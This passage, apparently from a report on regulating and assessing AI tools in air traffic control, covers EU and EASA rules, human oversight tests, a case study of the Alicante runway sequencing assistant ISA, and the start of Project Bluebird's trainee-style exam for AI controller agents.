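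The amendment also postponed the high-risk obligations. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in products under EU safety laws. Control centres do not have to meet Article 14 by either date, because their duties will depend on the aviation rules.

A change to the definition of "safety component" may matter more. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance or performance optimisation no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. If a tool proposes shortcuts to save fuel, whether a bad shortcut endangers anyone depends partly on whether controllers would notice it. A developer who assumes that controllers would notice could conclude that the tool is not a safety component.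 The Commission's duty to consider human oversight would then not cover the tool, although oversight is meant to ensure that somebody notices such errors. Evidence about how controllers handle the tool's errors should therefore come before the classification.

### EASA's proposal and guidance

On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI. It would create detailed specifications for trustworthy AI at EASA's levels 1 and 2, covering technical assurance, human factors and ethics. The trade news site Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to add these generic specifications to the regulations for each part of aviation. Until that happens, they will have little direct force in a control centre. In September 2026, EASA (2026) listed its recent AI work for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities,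 and the list did not include a second proposal.

EASA's guidance is more detailed. Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, from March 2024, covers machine learning at levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) released a draft Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 for ten weeks of comments. The draft adds level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, which MAHALO used for its optimised advice, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. Developers can use the guidance to anticipate what a regulator will ask, but it is not law. Research projects such as HUCAN, a SESAR project on certifying advanced automation, can only recommend changes.

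| Status | Document and date | Relevance to the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Binding on service providers | Regulation 2017/373 (2017) | Requires a safety assessment of changes to staff, procedures and equipment |
| Binding on the Commission when it writes aviation rules | AI Act (2024), amended July 2026 | Requires it to take human oversight and other high-risk requirements into account |
| Proposed rules | NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Would set specifications for levels 1 and 2 |
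| Guidance | Concept Paper Issue 2 (March 2024) | Sets objectives for explanations, teaming and user error |
| Draft guidance | Concept Paper Issue 03 (June 2026) | Extends the guidance to level 3 and more AI techniques |
| Research recommendations | HUCAN's papers (2024 onwards) | Call for enforceable human factors standards and better measures |

### Five objectives and how weak tests can seem to meet them

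EASA divides human-AI teaming into cooperation (level 2A) and collaboration (level 2B). In cooperation, the tool helps the controller reach the controller's goal, and designers assign tasks to each in advance. In collaboration, the controller and the tool work on a shared goal and can reassign tasks as the situation changes, so each needs current information about what the other is doing. EASA also distinguishes explanations for the user during the operation from those for engineers and investigators. The level of detail should suit the situation, much as Hurter and colleagues recommended after ARTIMATION.

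The Concept Paper turns these ideas into objectives that an applicant should meet. One is that a tool should tolerate its users' errors. Suppose a controller clears a flight to level 340 but enters 360, so the tool predicts a climb that won't happen. The tool could compare the entry with the level the crew has selected in the cockpit, which many aircraft transmit, and flag the difference. To test this, assessors could introduce likely slips into a simulation and record how many the controller corrects while a normal instruction would still work. This would be stronger evidence than a low count of typing errors in a quiet trial, or a statement that the tool asks controllers to confirm each entry, though both are much easier to report. Controllers soon click a confirmation box without reading it if it appears every time.

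Explanations should also come at the right time, given how urgent the situation is and what the user needs. A developer could test this convincingly by giving controllers faulty advisories eight, four and two minutes before a conflict, with and without the explanation, and counting how many they reject in time. A developer might instead show that the explanation appears within half a second, but this doesn't measure how quickly controllers can read it. Testing comprehension without time pressure, as ARTIMATION did, is also misleading, because controllers in a busy sector rarely have a minute to study one display.

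A tool should indicate how reliable its output is, but an average can hide errors in that indication. Suppose a tool labels each of 10,000 advisories "98 per cent reliable". In ordinary weather, 99 per cent of 9,800 are sound, but near thunderstorms only 60 per cent of 200 are. The label matches the overall rate of just over 98 per cent, but it is far too high near storms, where controllers most need a warning. Assessors should check the label separately for each kind of difficult condition, with enough cases of each to detect such a difference.

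Another objective for teaming is shared situation awareness. The usual freeze test, which pauses a simulation to question the controller about the traffic, measures only the controller's awareness. A controller may answer every question correctly while the tool is still using a flight level that the next sector refused by telephone a minute earlier. A better test would include that phone call and measure whether the controller realises that the tool lacks the information, and how long the controller takes to enter it.

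The controller's role also has to be one that a person can perform. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants, "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?" To answer this, the applicant would need to make the tool fail at a busy moment, with the usual number of staff, and show that controllers can recover. A written procedure for monitoring the tool and intervening when necessary is not enough, even if a panel of experts has approved it.

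### SESAR's human performance assessment

EASA's objectives mostly describe what an applicant should achieve. SESAR has a more developed process for gathering evidence, which research teams follow as a design matures. Its human performance assessment is organised around four claims: people's roles fit their abilities and limits, the technology supports their tasks, teams and communication also support those tasks, and the project has considered the training, staffing and acceptance the change requires.

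The team breaks these claims into narrower ones and picks out those the new tool could affect. For each, it records possible problems and benefits, plans a study, and turns the findings into recommendations or design requirements. The team logs each problem with its evidence and current status, so a concern from an early workshop should still be visible when the team prepares its final simulation.

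In a hypothetical example, a team might follow one problem, which is that controllers may approve a turn without noticing that the tool has used an old speed.

| Maturity | Typical evidence | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|
| TRL 2: concept | Task analysis and a workshop with controllers | Open. The display should show the assumed speed |
| TRL 4: early prototype | Small simulation of part of the task | Open. 6 of 10 controllers miss the old speed, so designers add a warning |
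| TRL 6: near-final prototype | Realistic simulation with full traffic and a normal team | 2 of 20 controllers miss it. The team proposes to close the issue |

The design has improved, but it is too early to close the issue. With 2 misses among 20 controllers, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to about 30 per cent. The team might decide that this is acceptable because other safeguards exist, in which case it should list them in the log with evidence that they work. Promising to train controllers to check speeds would be a weaker basis for closing the issue, because the team would have no evidence that training helps.

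The log also contains only problems that somebody thought of, and listing manageable issues separately can obscure a dangerous combination of them, like the one at Überlingen.

### The gaps HUCAN found

Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation* (2024), reviewed certification approaches for the HUCAN project, including EASA's guidance, the AI Act and several technical standards. They judged these against nine criteria and found a "human gap". The approaches treated trust, accountability and human-technology interaction mostly as abstract principles, while the concrete requirements concerned the technology. Lanzi and colleagues warned that this could leave people overreliant on automation or poorly prepared to step in, and called for enforceable standards.

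The project also found that developers know more about a tool's weaknesses than the regulators who approve it or the organisations that use it. When it tried out EASA's and SESAR's scales on four examples, it was sometimes unclear how to classify a tool that detects or predicts something and also supports a decision. Liability was also unclear, particularly for systems that switch between full automation and shared work.

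None of these gaps has fully closed. EASA's 2025 proposal would go furthest on the human gap by turning human factors guidance into specifications. But Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues later found, in *HUCAN*, that EASA's guidance lacked standard methods for assessing human factors and performance indicators specific to AI. SESAR has the methods but needs measures of teaming and trust. Lanzi and colleagues suggested combining the two, which seems sensible because requirements without agreed tests encourage the weak evidence described above.

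Combining the SESAR and EASA systems will take some work. SESAR treats safety as one of several performance goals, which a project must preserve while improving the others, whereas EASA judges everything by its effect on safety. SESAR also has no direct counterpart to EASA's "learning assurance", the evidence that developers have trained and tested a model properly. The experts who reviewed HUCAN's work, some of them from EASA, supported its comparison of the two systems. But developers found HUCAN's own assessment method hard to apply and asked for practical instructions.

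Progress on information and liability has been slower. EASA's 2026 paper suggests that authorities consider what documents, test evidence and audit access they need, and who remains responsible when advanced automation makes a decision. Regulators now recognise both problems, but their questions are still roughly the ones HUCAN raised in 2024.

### Ten seconds to override

Human oversight needs to be tested as well as required. Suppose a level 2B tool detects a conflict and will turn one of the aircraft in ten seconds unless the controller objects. The controller has full authority, good training and an override button, but can judge whether the turn is safe only from information the tool provides.

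On a literal reading, this design meets much of Article 14. The controller has learned the tool's limits, knows about overreliance and can override or stop the tool. But the article also requires effective oversight, and the time available makes this doubtful. If the tool gives no alert and the controller looks at each aircraft once a minute, the chance of looking at the right one within ten seconds is one in six. With an alert, noticing and reading it might take four seconds, leaving six. At a second or two per aircraft, the controller could then check between three and six others, in a sector that may contain 15. If the radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, as it did in Zurich, it might not change before the turn.

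More time alone would not solve the problem. If the tool has assumed the wrong speed, its display will show the turn as safe however long the controller looks at it. A controller who cannot tell sound turns from faulty ones will override both equally often. Suppose 100 of 10,000 turns are faulty and the controller overrides 10 per cent of all turns. That stops 10 faulty turns and 990 sound ones. The controller has done extra work, but 90 of the 9,000 turns that go ahead are faulty, which is 1 in 100, the same rate as before.

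The button may still be useful, for example when the controller knows that a pilot has reported an emergency or sees the tool turning an aircraft it has already turned twice. But the safety case cannot rely on the controller to catch a wrong speed. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it wants the effort spent on assurance to match the reliance placed on the system.

The reliability a tool needs can depend heavily on how often controllers catch its faulty turns. Suppose the target is no more than one uncorrected faulty turn in 100,000. If controllers catch 90 per cent of faulty turns, the tool can produce one in 10,000. If they catch 5 per cent, it can produce only about one in 95,000, so developers have to make it nearly as reliable as if nobody were supervising. Assessors would estimate the catch rate by inserting faulty turns into a simulation with the real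 ten-second limit and comparing how often controllers override these with how often they override sound ones. If the two rates are about the same, controllers are not distinguishing faulty turns from sound ones, and the override is not working as oversight.

Designers could instead give the controller an independent source, such as a second conflict probe with its own software and speed data. They could also have the tool propose the turn several minutes earlier and wait for approval. For conflicts that leave only ten seconds, it may be safer for a thoroughly proven system to instruct the pilots directly, as TCAS does, and immediately report those instructions to the controller.

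There is still a strong case for keeping a person in authority. Developers can't fully specify how a learned model will behave, and conditions in service may differ from those in the data they used. Controllers can take account of things that no tool has recorded, and staff can reduce traffic when a tool fails, as they did during the British flight-plan failure. Giving a licensed controller clear authority also avoids confusion about who should act, which is dangerous when someone must act within seconds.

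The main criticism is that authority on paper can leave the controller answerable for errors that nobody in that position could have caught. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In the ten-second case, an investigator could truthfully write that the controller had the power to stop the turn and did not use it. Stroeve and colleagues expect greater automation to have considerable legal implications for how developers, service providers and their staff share responsibility. EU rules on incident reporting limit when an employer may punish staff for honest mistakes they have reported, but do not prevent prosecution under national criminal law.

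The criticism is convincing where tests show that controllers cannot detect the error, but that doesn't mean they should lose the power to intervene. A regulator can require the override but count it as a safeguard only as far as the tests support. Before the tool enters service, the service provider should record which errors it expects controllers to catch and how often they caught them in simulation. If a faulty turn later leads to an accident, investigators can compare the controller's actions with that record and ask the developer and the service provider to account for the errors that controllers were unlikely to catch.

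## A runway sequencing assistant for Alicante tower

The Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA) proposes the order in which aircraft should land and take off at Alicante, Spain's busiest single-runway airport. It is a level 2A prototype, so the controller keeps full authority, and it has not gone into service. Researchers examined it with seven methods, from a two-hour questionnaire to a full simulation, and published an unusually detailed account. They have not yet tested how often controllers would notice ISA's mistakes.

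ISA came from HAIKU, a project in which 15 organisations developed AI assistants for six aviation tasks, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. The project ended in August 2025. TRIMIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, an entry in a European Commission database of transport research, lists the project's total cost as €8.2 million. Stroeve and colleagues used ISA to try out an assessment framework they had developed in HUCAN, the SESAR certification project. They chose ISA partly because it was one of HAIKU's more mature prototypes and licensed controllers had already used it in a realistic simulator.

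### From landing times to a runway order

At a busy airport with one runway, controllers have to fit departures into the gaps between arrivals. They usually work out the order in their heads, from flight data and their experience of how long aircraft take to taxi and land. ISA works out the order in three stages.

First, a machine learning model uses each arriving aircraft's type, position and speed to predict how many seconds remain until it lands. The developers trained the model on about 1,000 hours of simulated Alicante traffic, with roughly 10,000 landings and 10,000 departures. The model has one version for each runway direction.

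An optimiser, which uses conventional mathematics rather than machine learning, then chooses the order. As Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, explain, it looks for the order in which the last aircraft finishes as early as possible. In simplified form, if tᵢ is the time at which aircraft i uses the runway, rᵢ the earliest time it could do so, and s the required gap between aircraft, the optimiser solves

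minimise the largest tᵢ, with tᵢ ≥ rᵢ, and tⱼ ≥ tᵢ + s whenever j follows i

For an arrival, r comes from the predicted landing time, and for a departure it depends on pushback and taxi times. Alicante's controllers supplied further constraints.

Finally, the display numbers the aircraft in order on the controller's electronic flight strips, and fixed rules generate a short explanation. In an example from Stroeve and colleagues, one aircraft is about to land, KLM321 will then take off, and BAW412 will land third. BAW412 approaches faster than expected, which leaves too little time for the take-off, so ISA moves BAW412 up to second. Its new number blinks in a magenta box, with an arrow and a note that the aircraft is approaching too fast. ISA may detect the excess speed while BAW412 is still too far out for a controller to normally notice it.

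A modest error in the predicted landing time can reverse the order, even though the optimiser finds the best order for the times it receives. Suppose KLM321 can take off 75 seconds after the first landing, and BAW412 can land 80 seconds after that takeoff, at 155 seconds. If the model predicts that BAW412 will land at 150 seconds, KLM321 has to wait. If BAW412 actually lands at 180 seconds, KLM321 leaves at 255 seconds instead of 75, a needless delay of three minutes. Now suppose the model predicts 180 seconds but BAW412 arrives at 140. KLM321 has already taken off, the gap is 15 seconds too short, and BAW412 may have to go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away.

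ISA's explanations come in four levels of detail, out of the six that the psychological theory behind them allows. The developers expected controllers to need less than 5 seconds for an overview of the traffic, less than 10 for the main reason for a change, and up to a minute for the data behind it. The fourth level is a log for reviewing the shift afterwards. At 40 landings and take-offs an hour, an aircraft uses the runway every 90 seconds, so controllers can realistically read only the first two levels at busy times.

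The short text that Venditti and colleagues describe gives the expected time on the runway and, after a swap, the callsign of the aircraft now ahead or behind. It shows the controller ISA's decision but is little help in judging whether the predicted landing time is right. "Approaching too fast" is more useful because the controller can compare it with the speed on the radar.

### Acceptance without a click

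Controllers accept or reject a new order through the work they would do anyway. To reject the change in the example, the controller clicks on KLM321 and clears it for take-off by radio. ISA then restores the old order. To accept it, the controller lets BAW412 land first. If the controller does nothing, the blinking stops after ten seconds and the new order stays.

This saves clicks when the controller is busiest, but ISA's log of changes cannot show whether a controller who did nothing agreed with a change or missed it while looking out of the window. The blinking lasts ten seconds, which is also the most that the developers allowed for reading the main reason, so a controller who looks back halfway through may not have time to finish reading.

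Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) report in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* that, in HAIKU's first round of tests, some controllers had already overlooked the arrows that marked a new order.

Tacit acceptance also complicates ISA's classification as level 2A. No aircraft moves until the controller clears it, which fits that level, but the displayed plan changes unless the controller objects, which is closer to level 2B. Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, describes HAIKU's tower assistant as able to take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. This matters because controllers use the strips to decide which aircraft to clear next. The display could keep a changed number marked until the controller selects the strip or clears one of the aircraft involved. Several marks might stay on the screen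 in heavy traffic, but each would show a change the controller had not yet dealt with.

### The seven-step cycle

The team applied seven of the ten performance areas in HUCAN's framework to ISA: safety, resilience, human factors, efficiency, accountability, responsibility and liability. It left out security, social effects and environmental effects. Accountability largely means managing risks in a way that others can check, responsibility means who is in charge of what, and liability means who is legally answerable.

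In the first step of the cycle, assessors set the objectives, scope and criteria. For ISA, the criterion was performance compared with current operations. In the second step, they describe the whole joint system, including people's tasks and the other equipment. In the third, they list conditions that could vary, such as slow reactions, a shift handover, a blocked radio channel, unusual winds, a military aircraft with an odd speed profile, or a sudden breakdown of ISA. In the fourth, they combine these conditions into critical scenarios.

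In the fifth step, assessors examine the scenarios for each performance area. In the sixth, they rate each area as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, and give more than one rating if they are too uncertain to choose. In the seventh, they improve the assessment with better data or methods and repeat the fifth step.

If the ratings are poor, the design goes back for changes at the same readiness level. If they are good enough, the assumptions behind them become requirements for the next level. For example, if the assessors assumed that a communication link fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, the designers would have to provide a link at least that reliable.

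### A missed change and a rejected one

Stroeve and colleagues worked through two critical scenarios. In the first, an aircraft is due to land before another takes off. ISA predicts that the departure has time to go first and swaps their order. The controller is distracted by something near the runway and misses the blinking. On looking back, the controller is briefly confused, then follows the displayed order and clears the departure late. The arriving aircraft is now close, and its crew goes around.

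Some invented figures show how the controller's delay and an error by ISA can combine. Suppose ISA predicts that the arrival will land 150 seconds after the swap, and that the departing aircraft needs 90 seconds after its clearance to get off the runway. The table gives the time left between the take-off and the landing.

| Controller clears the departure | Arrival lands after 150 seconds, as predicted | Arrival lands after 120 seconds |
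|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds after the swap | 50 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 40 seconds after the swap | 20 seconds | **10 seconds too few** |
| 70 seconds after the swap | **10 seconds too few** | **40 seconds too few** |

Assessors need to test controller delays and prediction errors together. A 40-second delay by the controller or a 30-second prediction error is harmless alone, but the two combined cause a go-around.

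ISA recalculates the order continuously, so it might reverse the swap when time runs short. But controllers in the simulator complained that its updates lagged, and if the predicted landing time is wrong, ISA may not detect that time is short. Designers could have ISA show the latest safe time for clearing the departure and withdraw the proposal after that. This would protect against the controller's delay, but not against a wrong prediction.

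In the second scenario, the departure is first in the sequence, and ISA moves the arrival ahead of it because it predicts there is no longer enough time for the take-off. The controller disagrees and clears the departure. The arrival may have to go around if ISA was right, but if ISA was wrong, the controller has avoided a needless delay. The rejection rate alone would not distinguish these cases.

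The two scenarios also show that the consequences of wrong advice differ. Holding back a departure unnecessarily delays traffic, whereas fitting one in when there is too little room can cause a go-around or, if nobody recognises the danger, a runway collision. Assessors should count these errors separately.

### Six inexpensive methods

The effort that each method took, and its main contribution, were as follows.

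| Method | Effort | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Safety scanning | 2 people, 1 day | A list of topics that need attention |
| User requirements analysis | 10 people, 5 days | Division of tasks between controller and ISA |
| Task analysis | 4 people, 2 days | A timeline of what the controller and ISA each know |
| Structured hazard session | 7 people, 1 day | Possible failures and safeguards |
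| Human factors review | 6 people, 1 day | Answers on 95 requirements |
| Human-in-the-loop simulation | 8 people, 90 days | Controllers' experience with ISA in realistic traffic |
| Responsibility, accountability and liability analysis | 2 people, 1 day | Gaps in the organisation's plans |

If everyone worked for the whole period, the simulation took 720 person-days and the other six methods took 75 between them.

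Safety scanning is a questionnaire with 108 questions based on 22 principles of safe design. One expert completed it with a moderator's help in under two hours. The answers showed that the developers had not yet considered fuel emergencies, hijackings or possible military activity, and that controllers' training would need to include examples of ISA's errors.

Early discussions with controllers led to a rule that ISA should suggest no more than the next three aircraft to use the runway. For the task analysis, researchers drew up a timeline of what was happening, what the controller believed and what ISA had calculated. Kirwan and colleagues used similar timelines to examine failures. If the connection between ISA and the display broke, the sequence on the screen would stop updating, and controllers might think it was stable. The Zurich controller similarly could not tell whether the conflict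 alert was disabled or had detected no conflict. Unannounced flight-school aircraft were also a problem because they arrived without an electronic strip and ISA did not automatically include them.

The structured hazard session, or HAZOP, included two human factors specialists, the ISA product owner and three tower controllers who had used the first prototype. At each step of the timeline, they used guidewords such as "not done" and "too late" to think of possible failures. For "not done", they imagined ISA failing to detect a fast arrival. They expected controllers to change the order themselves, perhaps a little late, and did not consider this a safety problem. A false alarm worried them more, because it could reduce trust and produce a dangerous order.

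The first judgement seems too optimistic because it depends on controllers still finding what ISA misses after they have come to rely on it. Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment gives reason to doubt that they will. The participants ended the session confident that they could compensate for ISA's failures, but that doesn't show they would notice those failures.

They also recommended an accept-or-reject function, a short grace period before ISA changes the order, and test scenarios in which ISA is wrong. The team had therefore identified the need to test error detection in time for the final simulation, but the simulation did not include such a test.

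For the human factors review, the team used HAIQU, a web application that contains 180 requirements for people working with AI. They applied 95 of these to ISA and left training and organisational readiness for later. The design team answered the questions during a one-day meeting with human factors specialists. Two of the unmet requirements directly affect error detection. ISA gave no estimate of its uncertainty and did not let controllers see which data it had ignored.

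Some of the positive answers in such reviews are doubtful. In an earlier review, the team described ISA's alert as "pretty clear" although participants had missed the arrows. The HAIQU answers cited blinking and exclamation marks as warnings to controllers about their own mistakes, but controllers in the final simulation asked for clarification of what both meant. The designers' positive answers are best tested with controllers.

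### Eight controllers in the simulator

In spring 2025, eight tower controllers with 3 to 17 years of experience each worked a session in a full-scale simulator of Alicante tower, with ISA running on a laptop beside them. After training, they handled a long scenario with a busy period of 40 landings and take-offs an hour, and they could choose whether to use ISA. Researchers then interviewed them. Stroeve and colleagues take the results from HAIKU's second validation report, which Carl Westin wrote in 2025.

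The controllers liked ISA mainly as an extra safety net, because it highlighted possible conflicts. They found the explanations clear, though some wanted them earlier to have more time to react. They also asked for more visible changes, faster updates and sounds for critical warnings. Some found ISA too conservative and sometimes inefficient, partly because controllers differ in how closely they space aircraft.

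These opinions on the design are useful, but the simulation gives weak evidence about safety, mainly because nobody deliberately inserted wrong advice. Even with such advice, eight sessions would have been a small test. If controllers typically miss one wrong advisory in five, and each of the eight had faced one, there would still have been about a one-in-six chance that all of them caught theirs.

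The simulator may also have made ISA look more accurate than it would be in service. The developers used simulated Alicante traffic both to train the landing-time model and to test ISA. The model could therefore have learned unrealistic patterns, such as aircraft slowing down too regularly, that also made its predictions more accurate in the test. The training data also averaged only 20 landings and take-offs an hour, half the rate in the busy period, though it presumably included busier spells. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety* lists a separate HAIKU report on the accuracy of the project's AI models, but the published assessment gives no error figure for ISA's landing times.

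One test objective was weaker than the EASA objective it came from. EASA wants a tool to tolerate its users' errors. The ISA version required the tool to adjust to controllers' manual inputs and keep suggesting a sequence. All the controllers agreed that ISA adapted appropriately to their decisions. But a tool that adapts to every input will also adapt to a mistaken one, so their agreement does not show that ISA tolerates errors.

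### The ratings

The first prototype was at readiness level 4 on both the technology and human scales. The final prototype had completed level 5, and the simulation tested it for level 6. Stroeve and colleagues describe the ratings as illustrative.

| Area | First prototype | Final prototype | Main reasons for the final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Any of the three ratings | Acceptable or tolerable | An extra safety net, but controllers may miss wrong advice |
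| Resilience | Any | Acceptable or tolerable | Earlier warning of conflicts, but predictions may fail in real or unusual conditions |
| Human factors | Any | Acceptable or tolerable | Clear explanations, sometimes late; possible overreliance |
| Accountability | Any | Acceptable or tolerable | A safety plan exists, but no method for monitoring risks from AI in service |
| Responsibility | Any | Any | Clear reporting lines, but the developers' responsibilities are undefined |
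| Liability | Not assessed | Tolerable or unacceptable | Controllers may be liable after following wrong advice |
| Efficiency | Not assessed | Tolerable | Conservative advice that does not suit every controller |

The first prototype's ratings were almost uninformative because they were compatible with every possible verdict. Further work narrowed four of the five ratings and added two areas, a reasonable result for a design still in development.

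The final safety rating is harder to justify. To rule out "unacceptable", the assessors needed evidence that controllers using ISA would not perform much worse than they do today. They had evidence that controllers valued the warnings, but none on how often ISA gives wrong advice or how often controllers notice when it does. Under the framework's rule for uncertain results, "unacceptable" should probably have remained possible until somebody tested both.

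### Liability for following advice

At level 2A the controller is in command and could be legally liable after following wrong advice, or after ignoring sound advice and causing an incident. Stroeve and colleagues regard these as the difficult cases, and their analysis is speculative because no court has yet dealt with such a tool. Liability should be simpler to assign if the controller could not override the AI's error or was not using the AI at all.

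The argument for holding the controller responsible is that somebody has to decide, and the controller can see the traffic, speak to the crews and reject ISA's proposal. But if ISA is nearly always right, controllers will naturally rely on it, especially if managers increase traffic because of it. New controllers who have always worked with ISA may never gain the experience to overrule it. The controller would also be less to blame if the displays were confusing, the explanations were misleading or the training never showed ISA failing.

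Under aviation's "just culture" principle, it is unfair to blame the controller on duty in such cases if another controller would probably have done the same. The missing error test, run as simulations with inserted errors, could provide evidence of this. If 15 of 20 controllers accept the same wrong advisory, it is hard to argue that the one involved in an incident was unusually careless. The test would therefore help to settle questions of liability as well as safety.

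Tacit acceptance makes an investigation harder because, if the log records only that an order went unchallenged, investigators cannot tell whether the controller noticed it. The log should at least record what the display showed, how long it blinked and whether the controller opened an explanation, although even then investigators could not be sure what the controller had seen.

An interviewer asked a director of the air traffic organisation that was helping to develop ISA 40 questions to explore who would answer for an incident. Asked to imagine a near-collision on the runway that involved ISA and became public, the director said the organisation would relieve the controller, save ISA's logs and suspend the tool while staff checked it. Operations would resume quickly but probably at lower capacity, which the tower would need to have measured beforehand. The director's top research priority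 was preventing skill fade.

The director also promised to monitor ISA's performance constantly. But the organisation does not use AI-based systems yet, and according to the assessment, methods for monitoring and learning from such operations are still undefined. The interview helped find gaps like this one, but the answers describe intentions. Stroeve and colleagues recommend running mock legal cases before a real accident reaches the courts.

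### Why ISA was not ready for operational testing

The next stage, readiness level 7, would have meant testing ISA in a working tower. Stroeve and colleagues concluded that it had not even fully reached level 6, because the simulation had revealed too many changes to make first. They advised the developers to:

- make changes to the order more prominent, add optional sounds for critical warnings, speed up updates and give explanations earlier;
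- show how certain ISA is of its advice, and develop the landing-time model with data from real operations;
- train controllers to recognise conditions in which ISA is less reliable, and have them work without it from time to time;
- define the responsibilities and liability risks of developers, maintenance engineers, controllers and managers.

The design and management teams accepted all the advice. The published examples do not include the accept-or-reject function or the grace period from the hazard session, although both are relevant to the problem of unnoticed changes.

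The assessment also suggests making ISA less conservative, which could make it less safe. Suppose errors in the predicted landing time follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 seconds, and ISA adds a 30-second buffer. About 2 per cent of arrivals would come early enough to use up the whole buffer, and cutting it to 15 seconds would raise that to about 16 per cent. The real figures may be quite different, but the developers should measure the errors and find out how often controllers catch them before reducing the buffer.

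Adapting ISA to each controller's style could have similar effects. Stroeve and colleagues warn that it might reduce ISA's safety value, complicate teamwork and increase liability, particularly if a controller had chosen smaller margins before an accident.

The paper proposes three ways to reduce the uncertainty: inserting wrong advice into simulations, checking the landing-time model against real traffic and unusual conditions, and building a computer model of the whole runway operation. The runway model would simulate thousands of cases, randomly varying how pilots and controllers respond, to estimate how often an aircraft enters the runway when it should not.

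It would make sense to check the landing-time model first. Recorded traffic would show how large its errors are and when they occur, without taking up controllers' time. Assessors could then insert realistic errors into a simulation. The computer model should come last, because the accident rate it produces depends partly on the share of errors that controllers catch, which its designers would otherwise have to guess.

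### How far to trust the framework

The framework's breadth is its main advantage. A review of safety alone might have missed that nobody had defined the developers' responsibilities, or that a change meant to improve efficiency could increase liability. The framework is also practical early in a project. The hazard session took about seven person-days and identified the most important missing test before the team ran a simulation that took a hundred times as much work.

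However, the results are almost entirely qualitative. The assessment contains no estimate of how often ISA would contribute to a runway incident, and the framework sets no limit on the number of "tolerable" ratings. Two teams could therefore reach different verdicts from the same evidence.

The people who supplied the evidence were also close to the project. Kirwan co-wrote the framework paper, developed the requirements behind HAIQU and co-wrote two of HAIKU's papers on ISA. The designers answered the HAIQU questions, and the director worked for an organisation that was helping to build the tool. These people know the prototype best and did report its weaknesses, but they may have judged those weaknesses too generously. Independent assessors should therefore rate the same evidence without seeing the original verdicts.

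Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has compared the framework with other methods. The ISA assessment therefore shows that the framework can produce useful advice, but not that its advice is better than that of existing methods. To test that, researchers could give the same early prototype to two teams, one using this framework and the other using SESAR's human performance assessment, and count how many of the serious problems found in a later simulation each team had predicted.

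The framework also excludes systems that keep learning in operation, because they have no fixed design to assess. This is a limitation for ISA because controllers in the early discussions wanted it to learn continuously from their feedback, and the simulation results suggest that it would need to learn individual working styles to improve efficiency much. The developers could instead collect feedback in service, retrain ISA separately and assess each new version before release. The director described a similar check, in which new training data would have to pass a benchmark that included simulation. Controllers would also have to learn each new version's weaknesses, which is a good reason not to release them too often.

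## Testing AI agents with the exam for trainee controllers

ISA only proposes an order for one runway. Project Bluebird, a British research project, is developing AI agents that control all the traffic in a simulated en-route sector, and it tests them with an adapted version of the course that human trainees take. The partners are NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. According to NATS's *Project Bluebird*, they want to learn how such agents could help and perhaps advise controllers in future, which is a more modest aim than replacing them.

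By August 2025, the better of the two agents examined had met the standard in three of the four competencies tested but failed the fourth, safety.

### The course and the exam

NATS teaches new trainees the fundamentals of en-route control in five months. Trainees study subjects such as weather and aviation law in class, and work through about 30 simulator exercises with an instructor, while "pseudo-pilots" play the aircraft crews. The exercises take place in Medway, a fictional sector designed to include problems found in a range of real sectors. The course must meet the legal requirements of the UK regulator, the CAA. Passing it only qualifies trainees for more advanced training, and they are still far from getting a licence.

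Carvell and colleagues held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to adapt the course for software, and called the adapted version Machine Basic Training. Developers can run their agents on the practice exercises as often as they like, but the test exercises stay hidden, as they do for trainees.

The tests run in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of British airspace. Pepper, Keane and colleagues checked its accuracy by replaying instructions that trainees had given in the college's simulator and comparing the aircraft's positions in the two simulations every six seconds (*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, 2026). Instructors had advised that differences of less than 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet would hardly affect the conflicts between aircraft. The average errors in all 31 practice exercises were well below those limits.

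The human course covers six competencies, and the agents' exam covers four of them.

| Competency | What examiners look for | In the agents' exam? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Aircraft stay apart, and would do so without further instructions | Yes |
| Controlling | Turns, climbs and descents are timely and suit the aircraft | Yes |
| Planning | The candidate finds conflicts early and allows for later traffic | Yes |
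| Coordination | Aircraft leave the sector as agreed with the next one | Partly: the researchers fix the agreements in advance |
| Communication | Radio messages are clear, correct and well timed | No |
| Human factors | The candidate has a good attitude to training and recovers from mistakes | No |

An exam consists of three half-hour runs. An instructor watches each run, grades every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved, and writes down the reasons. "Mostly achieved" allows for minor errors, and "partly achieved" means significant errors and cause for concern. A certified assessor then considers the reports together and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. To pass, a candidate needs a satisfactory rating in every competency. There is no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated error is unlikely to fail a candidate, but a repeated flaw in technique may.

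### Hawk and Falcon

Hawk, the first of the two agents, follows rules that its developers drew from training materials and long discussions with experts, and it doesn't plan beyond the next instruction. One set keeps aircraft apart, and another is meant to shorten their routes and the time they spend below cruising level. If two aircraft need to swap levels, for instance, Hawk can turn them onto separate headings so that they pass each other safely.

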